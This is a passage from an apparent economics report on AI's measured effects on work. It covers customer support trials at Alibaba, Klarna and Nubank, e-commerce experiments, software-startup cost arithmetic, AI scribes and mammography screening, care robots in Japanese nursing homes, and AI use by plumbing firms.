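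The 15% gain in support work is smaller than the 26% gain in early trials of coding assistants, but the coding estimate was so imprecise that the two results are compatible. Support work seems to have gained roughly as much as programming did from tools of that generation.

AI can speed up customer service without solving more customers' problems. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Workers with AI suggestions finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Among the best fifth of workers, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Staff handle several chats at once, and when top performers used the tool, they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly later in the chat.

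### When AI answers the customer itself

Alibaba also tested a system that deals with customers directly while a person supervises. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats that 647 workers handled in August 2024. The company had randomly assigned these workers to work with or without the system. The AI attempted 11,069 chats. The table compares these chats with similar ones that people handled from the start.

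| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Time taken | Rating out of 5 | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| Software passed on a problem the AI could not solve | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower (weak evidence) |
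| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |

Customers who dealt only with the AI came back for help no more often than others, so it apparently solved their problems about as well as a person would. They still rated it much lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the way it communicated. Only 17% of chats were rated, though, and the customers who left ratings may not be typical.

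The worst results came when software handed over an already annoyed customer to a worker, who then replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers. Supervisors who stepped in on their own judgement usually did so earlier, when more could still be fixed.

The effect on the whole operation was small because only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the AI to attempt. Even attempting all of those, it resolved only about 2% of all chats on its own and shortened the average chat by 3.2%. An older chatbot had already dealt with the easiest questions before customers reached these workers. Workers with fewer chats of their own also switched between customers less, and their ratings on chats the AI didn't handle rose by 0.09 points.

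Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe five AI agents at their employer, the digital bank Nubank. The most successful agent helps customers whose bank card has not arrived. It raised the share of customers who got help without a human by 29 percentage points compared with Nubank's earlier system. The new agent can track the delivery and order another card, while the earlier system could only look up general information or transfer the customer. Much of the gain may therefore come from connecting the model to the bank's systems, which is ordinary software work.

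The other four agents changed that share by between −1.5 and +7.5 points. Gupta and colleagues give only the changes, so their figures do not show what proportion of cases AI now resolves. All five agents raised customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. Four still scored 1 to 10 points below expert staff, and the one that helps people with overdue debts scored 24 points below. The true gaps may be larger, because people take over the cases that the AI cannot handle.

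A large part of the time an AI tool saves can come from bypassing clumsy software. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, AI tools cut the time support advisers spent on each case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Issuing a discount code used to take about 15 screens and 10 minutes. Advisers now type a request instead, but adding a button to the old software might have saved most of that time too.

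### Klarna automates, then hires

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, automated far more of its support than Alibaba did. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's support chats (reproduced in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna reported that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and were as satisfied as with human staff. It estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time people and expected it to improve the company's finances by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024).

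These are the company's own figures, without a comparison group, and it is hard to estimate from them how many jobs the chats represent. Dividing 2.3 million chats by 700 people gives about 3,300 chats per person each month. At 11 minutes a chat, one at a time, that would take 600 hours, nearly four times a normal working month. Either staff handled several chats at once or the 11 minutes included waiting time, so the fall from 11 minutes to 2 does not measure the labour saved.

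Klarna stopped hiring, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results. He told Fortune in December 2024 that he did this to prove AI could ultimately replace all jobs. Five months later he announced that Klarna was recruiting support staff again. FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring* reports that AI had cut costs but had not met the company's standards. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

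The new recruits would work remotely, logging in when they chose. Klarna hoped they would eventually replace the "few thousand human agents" it still used through outsourcing firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. So thousands of people had still been answering customers while Klarna was known for automating the job.

The reversal was also partial. A spokesperson told CX Dive that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. By early 2026, Klarna estimated that the chatbot did the work of more than 850 people, according to Sacra's investor research note *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* reports that in November 2026 the company gave a few early users an assistant that also helps with shopping, bookings and returns. Klarna seems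 to have found that AI could handle most inquiries but that the remaining third needed better human agents. An average satisfaction score can hide this, because the many customers with simple questions outweigh the few with difficult ones.

### Which features sold more

Online retailers can measure whether AI raises revenue as well as whether it saves time. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments that a large international shopping site ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Detailed sales data were available for five of the experiments.

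| AI feature | What shoppers or advertisers had without it | Period analysed | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A notice that no help was available | Two months | +16.3% |
| Search that interprets the shopper's words | Basic translation | Three tests of nine days | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | Five tests of one week | +2.1% |
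| Personalised phone notifications | About 2,000 standard messages | One day | +1.6%, not significant |
| Rewritten titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | Twelve days | −4.5%, not significant |

The features that worked did so by getting more visitors to buy. With the chatbot, for example, the share of shoppers who bought something rose from about 6% to a little over 7%. Spending per buyer did not rise noticeably.

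The chatbot's result depends heavily on the fact that it replaced no existing service, since the site had too few staff to answer questions before a sale. AI was worth most where it did useful work that no one had been doing. In a further test, the chatbot did about as well as human staff. Combining it with people who took over difficult questions brought in 11.5% more sales than people alone, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

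The rewritten advert titles drew fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model, which was not trained for advertising, left out words that shoppers search for. It is less clear that the notifications failed. Only about 40% of the people in the AI group received AI-written messages, and so few people bought anything that the data are consistent with a change in sales of between -5% and +8%. The number of buyers rose by 3%.

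The researchers had only the company's own analysis for the two remaining features. In that analysis, an agent that helped sellers contest reversed card payments increased their success rate by 15%, and live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

Fang and colleagues estimate that the chatbot, search, descriptions and notifications together added about $5 in sales per customer per year. This is revenue, not profit, and some of it may have come from other shops. Part of the gain could disappear if competitors add the same features. One of the researchers worked for the company and two consulted for it during the project, which is a reason for some caution, although random assignment limits how much anyone could bias the results.

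### Testing a change on thousands of people

A website can easily run a randomised experiment because its software assigns visitors at random, shows each group a different version and records what they buy. Nobody has to recruit volunteers or ask them to work without a tool they like. Nubank first showed each new version of its card-delivery agent to 1% of customers, then extended the versions that did well to more customers.

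The number of people a test needs depends on how small an effect the company wants to detect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two equal groups is

people per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share who buy without the change and d is the expected rise in that share. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of statistical significance. For the shopping chatbot, p was about 0.06 and d about 0.013, so roughly 5,300 people per group would do. The new product descriptions raised the share of buyers by only about 0.055 percentage points, from 4.3%. Detecting that takes more than two million people per group, and the site found nearly 2.4 million in week-long tests.

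Fast testing requires many customers as well as a website, so it favours large platforms over small software firms. A plumbing company that wants to know whether AI-written quotes raise its acceptance rate from 50% to 55% needs 1,600 quotes written with AI and 1,600 written without it. At 20 quotes a week, the test would take about three years, by which time the tool would be out of date. A software company with 500 customers has the same problem, although its product is entirely digital.

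Short tests are also better at detecting effects that appear quickly. Fang and colleagues tracked product returns for a year after purchase. They found no increase, and returns fell by 3.9% for the products with AI descriptions. Few companies wait that long. Klarna took more than a year to act on its concerns about quality, which a week-long test of chat times would not have revealed.

### How cheaper code opens smaller markets

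Most small software companies have neither Klarna's millions of chats nor a shopping site's traffic. Many sell vertical software, built for one trade or industry. For them, AI could matter most by reducing the number of customers they need.

Suppose two founders want to sell chimney sweeps a program that schedules visits and prints inspection certificates. All the figures here are invented. Each customer pays $1,200 a year and costs $500 a year to win and serve, which leaves $700. Writing and maintaining the program costs $280,000 a year, with the initial work spread over several years, and other fixed costs come to $70,000. The company breaks even when

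customers = fixed costs / (price − cost per customer) = $350,000 / $700 = 500.

| Fall in development cost | Fixed costs per year | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $350,000 | 500 |
| 20% | $294,000 | 420 |
| 50% | $210,000 | 300 |
| 80% | $126,000 | 180 |

If the founders can win one chimney-sweeping business in ten, they need a country with 5,000 such businesses at the old development cost, but only 3,000 if that cost halves. Halving the cost therefore makes any trade between those sizes worth serving. Even if the code were free, they would still need 100 customers to cover their other fixed costs.

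The 20% row is closest to what researchers have measured. GitHub developers who adopted AI tools made 20% to 30% more releases, which at unchanged pay would cut the cost of each release by 17% to 23%. The 80% row would require savings closer to those engineers reported when rewriting existing programs. AI can also lower the cost of serving each customer. If $300 of the $500 pays for support staff, the 15% gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found would save about $39 per customer and lower the figure in the third row from 300 customers to about 284.

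This arithmetic does not show that customers will come. Cheaper coding brought more apps to the large marketplaces, but those apps did not raise total use. A founder who can build ten products for what one used to cost may still have to find out which one people want.

Revenue per employee is an imperfect measure of whether AI lets software firms do more with fewer people, because other factors also affect it. Klarna reported $1.24 million per employee at the end of 2025, 3.6 times the 2022 figure, after cutting its headcount by 49%. But its revenue also grew by 104%, which would have doubled the figure even without job cuts, and its operating expenses fell by only 8%. Klarna is also a large lender, and people who work for its outsourcing firms may not appear in its headcount, so its figure is weak evidence about a five-person company selling specialised software.

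### When customers keep the savings

Competitors can also use AI to cut their development costs. Suppose the cost of developing the chimney-sweep program halves and a rival's offer forces the founders to cut their price from $1,200 to $920. Each customer now contributes $420, so the founders still need $210,000 / $420 = 500 customers. Those customers save $280 each, or $140,000 in total, which equals the fall in development cost. The founders are no better off and their accounts show no gain, even though AI has made the program much cheaper to produce.

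Customers may also build the program themselves, which would limit how much the founders can charge. A sweep whose time is worth $80 an hour and who spends an hour a month maintaining a home-made version gives up $960 a year. A $240 AI subscription brings the total to $1,200, so the sweep saves nothing over the original price, even before counting build time. If maintenance falls to 15 minutes a month, the total drops to $480. The founders cannot charge that little, because they spend $500 on each customer.

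The cost of maintenance therefore matters more here than the cost of writing the first version. The law firm reached a similar conclusion when it worked out the cost of its home-made recruitment dashboard and abandoned it. Selling one program to many customers also avoids a lot of duplicated work. If 500 sweeps each spent an hour a month on their own versions, they would use 6,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three full-time employees.

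In Koren and colleagues' model of free software, AI creates the same two pressures by lowering development costs and cutting the income developers get from users' attention. Each new project also draws users away from existing ones. With plausible parameter values, the supply of free software falls sharply unless income per user stays very close to its present level, because cheaper development offsets only a little of the lost income.

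That result does not apply directly to the chimney-sweep program, whose makers charge a subscription rather than depend on attention, and so are at risk only if customers stop paying. But people can leave a digital service quickly once AI offers a substitute. Koren and colleagues cite evidence that access to ChatGPT cut activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to it.

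A chimney sweep may have other reasons to stay with a software supplier. An insurer may accept certificates from a program it recognises, years of customer records may be hard to move, and the supplier may answer the phone when the calendar fails. Cheap code is less of a threat to a company that charges mainly for these things than to one that charges mainly for its code.

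## Trials in healthcare and evidence from care work

Hospitals depend on both information work and physical work. Doctors write notes, read scans and choose treatments, and most of the information they need for this can be given to a computer as text or images. Nurses and aides wash, lift and feed people. Researchers have tested AI on the information work in randomised trials, one with about 106,000 patients. The best evidence on the physical work comes from a few studies of Japanese nursing homes. Healthcare businesses report slightly above-average AI use, but they do both kinds of work, so this is weak evidence about bedside care.

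### Minutes saved by ambient scribes

An ambient scribe is software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues cite an average of 2.3 hours of documentation for every eight hours of patient care in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*. In the simulated visits in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, writing notes took up 36% of the visit without a scribe and 11% with one.

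Savings in real clinics have been much smaller. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to three groups for two months. One group was given the AI scribe Nabla, another was given Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and the control group kept its usual methods. Nabla cut the time spent writing each note by 9.5% relative to the control group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX made no clear difference. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors given Nabla spent 41 seconds less on each note than before, and the control group spent 18 seconds less. The 23-second difference adds up to less than eight minutes over a day of 20 visits.

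Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits, though. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system in which clinicians used an AI scribe for a median of 71% of notes. The 66 clinicians received it in three waves, in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. The scribe saved about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) of note-writing a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Without a few extreme values, the saving falls to about 20 minutes and the reduction in work outside normal hours is no longer statistically significant.

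The choice of product matters too. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 clinicians try two scribes in random order. One saved about three minutes a day more than the other. Nobody went without a scribe, so the trial cannot show how much time either saved compared with ordinary note-taking.

The simulation was probably so far off partly because its scribe wrote every note in its group, whereas many doctors in real clinics left the scribe switched off most of the time. Many doctors also already had quick ways to write notes. In Wisconsin, 56 of the 66 clinicians used templates before the trial, so they could already start from a partly written note without the scribe.

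### Did doctors see more patients?

Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. Those with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes and saw one more patient a week. Most clinicians with a scribe had chosen to have one, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised trials, but the sample is far larger.

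A clinician with 24 scheduled patient hours a week would save about 48 minutes, enough for one or perhaps two more visits. But clinics book appointments weeks ahead, and minutes saved between patients are hard to combine into a new slot. Some of the saved time also went to other computer work, so total time in the records system fell by only 13 minutes, less than the time saved on documentation. Work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly.

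Clinicians may have used some of the time saved to give patients more attention. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without it. Clinicians spent 77% of the consultation in eye contact with the patient, up from 70%, while the total time per patient hardly changed. A count of visits would not show this gain. However, the study covered only nine clinicians, all experienced users, and the observers must have known when the scribe was on.

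### Less exhaustion, occasional errors

Scribes seem to relieve doctors more than the time they save would suggest. In the Wisconsin trial, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment also rose, but not significantly. At UCLA, doctors with either product reported a lower workload and less burnout than the control group, even though DAX had saved no measurable time. Doctors may value being able to listen without typing. They also knew whether they had a scribe, so their answers may reflect pleasure at getting a new tool.

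Studies without a control group are less reliable. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% among 263 clinicians after 30 days with a scribe, but *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout. In the second study, computer logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes of note-writing a day, a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. These measures need not match because they cover different work and different people, but METR's programmers also overestimated how much time AI saved them. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that includes 13 studies of ambient scribes, rates the certainty of the evidence that they save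 time as low.

Doctors at UCLA said their AI scribe's notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes, giving them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy but 3.97 for drawing the information together. The model could have missed the same things as the scribe. A doctor who reads the draft straight after the visit can easily spot a wrong dose, but an omitted symptom is harder to notice. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports concern that such mistakes will lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Suppliers can also change the software without telling the hospital, so the Wisconsin team tests its records for sudden shifts every two weeks.

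### Who pays for a fuller note

The Wisconsin health system has saved money by replacing human scribes with AI. Before it adopted the AI scribe, 250 of its clinicians used virtual scribes, people who write the notes remotely. Now 35 do, and the cost of the service has fallen by $4.4 million, or roughly $20,000 for each clinician who stopped using it.

Hospitals can also earn more from each visit. American insurers pay according to codes for the patient's diagnoses and the complexity of the visit, and a more thorough note can justify a code that pays more. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. Those with AI scribes had 0.80 more visits a week than the others and billed slightly more per visit. At Medicare's rates this brought in an extra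 $3,044 a year per doctor, and insurers rejected no more claims than before. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate a gain of $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider.

Part of this money may pay for work that doctors had always done but never written down. Professional coders in Wisconsin checked 6,110 notes and found that billing diagnoses matched the documentation better when AI had drafted the note, with an average score of 6.9 out of 10 compared with 5.9. But a hospital's revenue also rises if the software encourages it to bill for illnesses that needed little treatment, and Holmgren and colleagues could not determine how much of the increase came from each.

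Insurers believe that much of the increase in billing from AI-assisted coding is overbilling. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield estimate that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million to costs through 2025. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing* gives a figure of about $2.3 billion, most of it for outpatients. In one of the association's examples, some hospitals recorded anaemia after childbirth much more often than before, without a matching rise in the care such patients would need. The association's totals are rough because it infers the use of AI from patterns like this. It also represents the companies that pay the bills.

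The American Hospital Association (2026), whose members have their own interest in the matter, attributes part of the change to new diagnostic coding systems, which lead doctors to report more specific and more serious conditions. It also accuses insurers of inflating codes themselves, citing $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. Still, insurers and providers in a working group at the Peterson institute agreed that coding had become more intensive as scribes spread, according to Axios.

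If a more detailed note leads an insurer to pay a hospital $1,000 more for the same visit, the hospital gains but the patient receives no more care. Insurers can pass the cost on in premiums. Axios reported in *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) that the consultancy PwC expects medical costs in employers' health plans to rise by 9% in 2027 and counts AI documentation tools among the largest causes. The same software might make a patient's doctor more attentive and also raise the patient's premium.

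### Reading mammograms

The benefit to patients is easier to see in breast screening. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to one supported by AI. The software scored each scan for risk, then sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also advised the radiologists as they read.

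*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, or about one more for every 700 women screened. False alarms did not rise significantly.

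Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Most of the additional cancers found in the MASAI trial were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that early treatment was worthwhile. A fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would be stronger evidence. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

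The trial's interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload. If the ordinary method takes 200 readings for 100 women, that leaves 112. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women, when the difference in cancers found was not yet significant. The interim results showed that radiologists could read much less without missing more cancers, and evidence that they also caught more came later.

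A British evaluation suggests similar savings are possible elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from the National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software would have cut reading time by 32% and found 17.7% more cancers. The researchers also ran the software at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold for flagging scans because the new scans differed too much from the old ones. So even for a wholly digital task, a hospital may have work to do before it gets the gains reported in a published study.

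### Why radiologists still have work

Screening programmes have too few radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme. In 2016, however, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind this software, said that people should stop training radiologists.

Besides reading scans, radiologists take biopsies, discuss difficult cases with surgeons, decide which scan a patient needs and supervise trainees. If reading took half of a radiologist's working hours and AI cut that time by 44%, the radiologist would save 22% of those working hours. That is a large gain, but it wouldn't remove the need for a radiologist. The one-half is an assumption, and a radiologist who read mammograms all day would save more.

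Demand is also rising. Guidelines now recommend screening women aged 45 to 49, or even 40 to 49, and those aged 70 to 74, as well as women in their fifties and sixties. If there are equally many women at each year of age and they all attend equally often, adding ages 45 to 49 and 70 to 74 raises the number of scans by half. With 44% fewer readings per woman, radiologists would still do 84% as much reading as before. Starting at 40 would raise that to 98%, offsetting almost the whole reduction. Each additional cancer that AI finds also creates work for the same department, because it leads to a biopsy and further scans.

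The third reason is that a person still reads every scan, even in MASAI, which cut the number of readers from two to one for most women. Where the rules require a doctor to sign each report, better software can save at most the second reading and some of the time spent on the first. Demand for radiologists could fall much faster if health services let software clear low-risk scans alone, so the current shortage of radiologists is not good evidence of how they would fare under different rules.

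### Advice during the visit

The *Augmentation or erosion?* review finds the strongest evidence of benefit from AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software points out something in an image. This fits the theory that AI helps most where people can check its answers. Whether a mammogram shows cancer is a fairly narrow question, and a biopsy or later diagnosis usually settles it. It is harder to judge a choice of treatment for someone who has a cough and a fever and can't afford tests.

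The largest test of a language model's advice in ordinary clinics comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and treat but are not doctors. Penda had tried software with fixed rules, but it could not handle the variety of cases. In February 2024 Penda introduced a language model called AI Consult. The second version, released in January 2025, checks the record in the background and interrupts only when it detects a likely mistake. Penda wanted to avoid alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they start ignoring them.

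*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a joint study by Penda and OpenAI, covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access to the AI tool. Patient-reported recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. Most primary care patients get better anyway, so detecting a health benefit would take a much larger study. The reviewers judged what clinicians had written down, so a tool that prompts clinicians to complete the record may improve the record more than the care. OpenAI supplied the model and had an interest in a good result.

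If the error figures reflect better care, patients benefit, but the clinic still sees no more of them per hour. AI advice can even slow staff down. The review of workload studies mentions one study in which software that detects abnormalities in images added to clinicians' work, and another in which sepsis alerts added to it.

### What a carer's hours consist of

Language models can help with far less of a home carer's work. A carer might, for example, spend a morning visit helping a man in his eighties who cannot get up alone.

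| Task | Minutes | What a language model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Helping him out of bed and to the toilet | 10 | Nothing |
| Washing and dressing him, checking his skin for sores | 15 | Answer a question about a mark on the skin |
| Making breakfast, helping him eat, giving tablets | 10 | Remind the carer which tablets are due |
| Changing the bed and tidying | 5 | Nothing |
| Writing up the visit | 5 | Draft the note from dictation |

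If AI wrote the note instantly, the visit would take 40 minutes instead of 45, a speed-up of 1.125 times, close to the plumber's limit. The carer also talks with him throughout, which adds no time but may be the part he values most. Nursing homes have a similar mix of tasks, including exercise and specialised help for people with dementia. A hospital nurse has more paperwork and more decisions, but still has to change the dressing and turn the patient.

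### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has tried harder than any other country to bring machines into care work. It expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. In 2017 its care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, slightly above the average minimum wage of 902 yen. From 2015 its prefectures began to subsidise care robots, typically paying half the price of each robot, up to about $1,000.

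*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot.

| Kind of robot | What it does | Share of homes, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Alerts staff when a resident gets up or falls | 14.9% |
| Transfer | Helps staff lift a resident from bed to wheelchair | 7.7% |
| Mobility | Helps a resident walk, bathe or use the toilet | 5.3% |
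| Communication | Keeps a resident company | 2.8% |

The most common robots in nursing homes were monitoring robots, which handle information and don't touch anyone. So even there, technology had spread furthest in the part of care that is easiest to digitize.

Care homes that buy robots may be better run to begin with. Those with a human resources manager, for instance, were more likely to have them. To account for this, Eggleston and colleagues used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise, which affected whether a home bought one but should not otherwise have affected its staffing. By this estimate, homes with robots had 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, and their managers were less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All the additional workers were on flexible, often part-time contracts.

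These estimates are surprisingly large for the effect of a few devices. The average home had 80 staff, so the 26% rise in total employment would mean about 21 more people. A simple comparison of homes with and without robots gives a difference of only 3% to 8%. The subsidy method removes some sources of bias, but it is valid only if prefectures with generous robot plans did nothing else to help homes recruit. The researchers controlled for two other kinds of subsidy but had only one year's data on each home.

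A later study by three of the same researchers followed homes between 2020 and 2022 and found a smaller effect. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 1.2 more care workers or nurses. Homes with more robots used restraints less, had fewer cases of bed sores and lost fewer staff. Robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people tried to do more. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) also found that care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. The robots may not have caused these differences, because a well-managed home might both buy robots and prevent bed sores.

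Whether this counts as higher productivity depends on the measure. The 2017 study found no effect on revenue, probably because long-stay homes were already about 97% full. Having more staff for the same number of residents means less output per worker, unless the additional part-timers mostly replaced hours that others had worked. The survey did not record hours. But if residents had fewer sores and carers had fewer back injuries, the robots may have done what the homes bought them to do. The workers and residents gained, taxpayers covered part of the cost, and the homes could not charge more because the government sets their prices.

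The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots, and concluded in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) that they created more work than they saved. Staff had to fetch a lifting machine, position it and put it away, and they soon went back to lifting by hand. A robotic seal and a small humanoid that led exercises both needed someone to supervise them. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, about 86% agreed that wearable lifting aids reduced workers' physical strain. Both findings could be true, since a machine can reduce strain and still take longer to use. The managers may also judge the strain less accurately than carers, who do most of the lifting.

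The devices have improved since then. By 2019, 43 of Japan's 47 prefectures subsidised them, and newer systems use AI to watch for danger, support people with dementia and organise staff's work. Most of these also process information. Outside Japan, according to Eggleston and colleagues, care homes have used robots only sporadically, and few studies anywhere have found that they consistently reduce workload.

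### Do people want a human carer?

People may refuse care from a machine even if it works well, which would protect care jobs however capable robots become. There is little evidence on this, partly because few people have had the choice. Patients readily accept AI that listens while a human treats them. Only 22 patients declined in the Wisconsin trial, and in Singapore 27 of the 39 surveyed said their doctor had focused on them more. Neither result shows how patients would feel about software replacing the doctor. Alibaba's customers rated the AI lower than a person even when it solved their problems about as well.

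Attitudes to physical help may differ. Japan's 2015 robot strategy aimed to raise the share of people who wanted to use robots in giving care from 60% to 80%, so a majority already favoured the idea. Some people may prefer a machine's help with using the toilet, where privacy matters more than company, and a person's help with meals. A survey question about "care" as a whole will not separate these preferences.

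Families' choices are better evidence of their preferences than their survey answers. In the later Japanese study, homes with more monitoring and transfer robots had longer waiting lists, so the robots did not seem to put families off. But those homes also employed more people, and the staff may have been what attracted families. Because prices are fixed, researchers also cannot observe how much more people would pay for a human carer. To measure that, someone would have to offer people the same quality of help from a person at one price and from a machine at a lower price, and no robot can yet provide help of that quality.

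## How plumbers, electricians and builders use AI

Plumbers, like home carers, do most of their work with their hands. But a plumbing company sets its own prices and can take on more customers if it finishes jobs faster, whereas Japanese nursing homes were nearly full and could not raise their prices. If AI helps a plumbing company, its sales or profits should eventually rise.

### One service call, step by step

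Suppose a customer calls a plumbing company at eight in the evening because water is dripping from a boiler. A voice agent answers, explains how to shut off the water, asks for a photograph and books a visit. Scheduling software assigns the job to a plumber who knows that make of boiler and will be nearby in the morning. At the house, the plumber photographs the boiler's label, and an app finds the manual and lists likely causes. The plumber takes off the cover, finds a worn pump seal and dictates a quote. Once the customer agrees, the plumber drains the boiler, replaces the seal, refills the system and checks that it holds pressure. The software then sends the invoice.

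| Step | AI's part today | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | In use: takes the call and books the visit | Handles upset customers and unusual emergencies |
| Scheduling | In use: picks the plumber and the route | Decides which customer waits when the day is full |
| Diagnosis | Helps through a phone or camera: identifies the model, suggests causes | Opens the boiler, takes readings, finds the leak |
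| Quoting | In use: drafts a price from the company's price list | Checks it and allows for surprises |
| Repair | Does nothing, apart from answering questions | All of it |
| Inspection | Helps through a phone or camera: fills in the checklist, files photographs | Tests the pressure, looks behind and underneath |
| Invoice | In use: writes it, sends it and chases payment | Settles disputes |

Some companies already use AI at almost every step except the repair. ServiceTitan's *2026 State of AI in the Trades* (2026) describes Gulfshore, a Florida air-conditioning company where AI finds customers, schedules and dispatches jobs, and supports technicians on site. ServiceTitan, which sells Gulfshore the software, says people are now needed only for the technician's physical presence. By that standard, the example plumbing company would still need seven of its ten staff.

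AI comes closest to the repair itself when technicians use it for diagnosis. BuildOps (2026), another software supplier, says technicians used its AI to scan equipment more than 100,000 times in one month. That is heavy use, but the figure doesn't measure how many scans led to a correct diagnosis or saved a second visit.

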